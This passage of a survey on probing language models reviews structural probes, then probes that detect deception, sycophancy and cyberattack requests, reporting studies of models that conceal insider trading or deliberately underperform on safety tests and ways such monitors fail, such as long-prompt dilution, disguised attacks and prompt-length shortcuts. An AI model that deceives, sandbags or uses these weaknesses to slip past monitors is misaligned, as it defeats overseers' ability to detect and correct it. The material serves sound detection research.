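A claim about tree distances makes a more detailed prediction than a claim about information. A word's identity carries information about its part of speech, so deleting all the mutual information between a vector and the part of speech would require deleting the word's identity. BERT would then predict words badly whether or not it uses parts of speech. A claim about linearly usable information specifies which directions to remove, but it predicts only that performance will get worse. A claim about tree distances specifies where the vectors should move to represent a different tree, and we can then use grammar to predict which words should become more likely.

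The experiment supports the use of tree distances more strongly than it supports Hewitt and Manning's linear version of the hypothesis. The linear distance probe also shifted BERT's predictions, but probes with hidden layers had larger effects. Tucker and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt the general preference for simple probes.

A theory that describes the whole vector allows a stricter test, because researchers can build the vector from the theory and put it in place of the real one. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, do this with tensor product representations, which pair each item with its role:

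$$h \approx W\,\mathrm{vec}\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

Here $f_i$ is a vector for an item, such as the word *linguist*, and $r_i$ is a vector for its role, such as subject. The operation $\otimes$ multiplies each entry of $f_i$ by each entry of $r_i$ to give a table of products, and vec turns a table into one long vector. The matrix $W$ and the constants $b$ fit the result to a particular network.

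The theory also yields linear probes. Suppose that the role vectors are (1, 0) for subjects and (1, 1) for objects. Multiplying the table for a sentence by (1, −1) returns the subject's vector, because (1, 0)·(1, −1) = 1 and (1, 1)·(1, −1) = 0. Zhang and McCoy report that probes built in this way perform about as well as trained ones. Their definition of probing is the geometric one, but it leads to a linear probe as a consequence instead of assuming one. (Fitting the equation still requires sentences with known roles.)

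In small recurrent networks that copy or reverse a list of six numbers, the rest of the network still produced the right output 99.97% of the time when the vector from the equation replaced the real one. The equation therefore captures almost everything those networks use. It fits large language models less closely. On sentences that all follow the pattern "the linguist will see the chef", it explained more than 60% of the variation in the vectors of Qwen3-8B, OLMo2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B.

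Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, argue against using probes for interventions, because the boundary a probe learns may not be the one the model uses. They adjust the vector directly to raise the score of *are* and lower that of *is*. This was more reliable than probe-based methods on tests of grammar, by Canby and colleagues' measures. The method is useful for controlling a model, but it pushes the model towards *are* by design, so the change in output is not evidence that the model relied on the subject's number.

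### Detecting deception

A probe used as a detector, for example to warn when a model deceives its user, needs to be accurate, whether or not the model acts on the signal the probe finds. There is also no reason to prefer a simple probe. If a large probe learns part of the task from its labels, that is an advantage, provided it still works on inputs unlike its training data.

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For deception, they told the model it was either an honest or a deceptive assistant, then supplied the beginning of a true statement as the model's reply. The reply's text was the same in both cases, and the probe received only the reply's vectors. They used similar pairs for sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false claim, and for high-stakes requests.

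They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random example of the behaviour above a random example without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The table shows the best of five probes on each set.

| Behaviour | Held-out examples of the training kind | New kind of data |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 1.000 | 0.992 (AI Liar), 0.706 (Roleplaying) |
| High stakes | 0.996 | 0.774 (real conversations) |
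| Sycophancy | 0.976 | 0.879 (arithmetic) |

One of the two new tests for deception, AI Liar, uses honest and deceptive replies that have the same wording and differ only in the instructions before them, as in training. In the other, Roleplaying, the instructions are the same and the replies differ. A probe that had learned to detect instructions to deceive, rather than deception itself, would therefore do well on AI Liar and badly on Roleplaying.

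The training design comes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, who in 2025 probed the much larger Llama-3.3-70B. Bajwa and Poesio report that the Apollo team's logistic-regression probe read layer 22 of 80 and reached 0.964 on Roleplaying. The Apollo team also tested its probes on models that concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed in safety tests.

Bajwa and Poesio consider model size a plausible reason for the gap between 0.964 and 0.706 on Roleplaying. They cite McKenzie and colleagues, whose probe for high stakes scored 0.887 on an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.916 on a 70-billion-parameter one. That difference is only 0.03, compared with 0.26 on Roleplaying, so size could explain the gap only if it matters much more for detecting deception than for detecting high stakes.

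A probe can also rely on simple cues, such as the length of a prompt. *Rift* (2026) describes a detector trained on one family of language models that recognises lies in other model families and other languages. But the prompts that called for lies were longer, averaging 73 tokens against 43 for the honest prompts. When the researchers padded the honest prompts to the same length, the detector still worked across languages but became less reliable across model families.

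### Reading a direction and writing to it

Bajwa and Poesio also added each probe's direction to the model's vectors to see whether this changed the model's behavior. For deception and high stakes, logistic regression was the best detector on new data, but the difference between the two class averages changed the model's behavior most. They measured this by asking the model whether the assistant in a transcript was being deceptive. On a scale where 1 is the normal gap between honest and deceptive transcripts, a strong push along the difference of averages shifted the answer by 1.53, while an equally strong push along the logistic-regression direction shifted it by 0.13.

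The best direction for detecting a property can differ from the direction along which the model's own vectors vary with that property. In the example with two coordinates, the best classifier computes $x_1 - x_2$, because subtracting $x_2$ cancels the unrelated quantity $n$. Turning a verb into a noun, however, requires adding 1 to the first coordinate and leaving the second unchanged. Moving along the classifier's direction (1, −1) until its output changes from 0 to 1 would also lower $n$ by 1/2.

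For sycophancy, a different kind of logistic-regression probe steered best. This may be because the honest and sycophantic replies in the data differ only in their last words, while the other directions came from averages over the whole reply.

Changing the model's judgement of a transcript also did not make the model itself deceptive. A second language model rated the first model's replies for deception from 1 to 10, and the ratings on Roleplaying never changed by more than 1.3 points. Because the direction affects how the model judges transcripts but hardly affects how deceptive its own replies are, a single intervention cannot show in general whether a model uses what a probe finds.

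### Detecting misuse when the inputs change

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes use vectors that Gemini 2.5 Flash already computes, so they cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as having another language model check each request. The team trained most of the probes on short prompts and some conversations, then tested them on long prompts, new conversations and attacks disguised as stories.

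The table shows the share of attacks that each detector missed. The last column is a weighted average that also includes false alarms. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack, since real attacks are rare.

| Detector | Short prompts (%) | Long prompts (%) | Conversations (%) | Disguised attacks (%) | Weighted error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 47.6 | 6.18 |
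| Attention probe | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 43.4 | 3.53 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 35.5 | 2.38 |
| Attention probe with rolling windows | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 42.5 | 2.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 20.7 | 2.04 |

The linear probe missed almost every attack in a long prompt because it averages over all tokens. Harmless long prompts in the test had more than 900,000 tokens on average. In a prompt that long, a 100-token request would contribute about one nine-thousandth of the average. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but even small weights on so many harmless tokens add up.

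Taking the highest score of any token avoids this dilution, but it makes false alarms more likely because any one token in a harmless text can score high by accident. One probe of this type raised a false alarm on 82% of harmless long prompts. As a compromise, the team selected a probe that computes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and takes the highest of these averages. Training on long prompts worked slightly better but cost 22 times as much.

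In Kramár and colleagues' results table, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro both have lower errors than any probe, although they write that one of their probes outperforms all the language models they tested. They also combined a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, so that the probe decided the clear cases and passed uncertain ones to the language model. The combination had a lower error than Flash alone, though the margins of error overlap, and cost about a fiftieth as much. Google has since used the findings to deploy probes in Gemini.

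This work does not depend on any of the four readings of a good score, because Kramár and colleagues choose the probe that makes the fewest serious errors and draw no conclusion about what Gemini represents. Their results also show a limit of mutual information and usable information, which are both averages over one population of texts. If that population contains only short prompts, a probe could extract all the usable information and still fail on long ones.

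### Finding the right place to read

The choice of tokens mattered as much as the type of probe in the Gemini study, and researchers usually choose tokens by trial and error. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (Dimofte, Bau and colleagues, 2026) looks for a way to predict where a property will be easy to read. It uses the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a change to a vector in one layer affects the final layer on average, and converts the result into probabilities for words. The paper calls a vector "loud" for a property if the lens gives a high total probability to words related to that property.

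They tested this on two models that reason in writing about how to move through a grid. The probes predicted which of four moves the model would choose if it had to answer at that point in its reasoning, and guessing would score 25%. On GPT-OSS-20B, a linear probe trained on random positions was right 75% of the time at the loudest positions and 66% at random ones. A probe with a hidden layer scored 82% and 72%. On Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the linear probe scored 43% and 35%. The pattern held when the team excluded places where the model had written a direction word, and when the probe predicted which side the goal was on, a label that comes from the grid, not the model.

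The lens alone predicted the move poorly. At the layer of GPT-OSS-20B with the strongest signal, it was right 27% of the time. The lens shows where the information is easy to read, but a probe is still needed to extract it. Dimofte and colleagues measure what they call decodability, which amounts to usable information for two probe families, scored by accuracy.

Because the lens reflects the network's effect on its output, these results suggest that a property is easiest to read where the network is likely to put it into words. This is only a correlation between what a probe can read and what the model does, and the team makes no causal claim. A direct test would be to change the vectors at loud and quiet positions and compare how often the model then chooses a different move.
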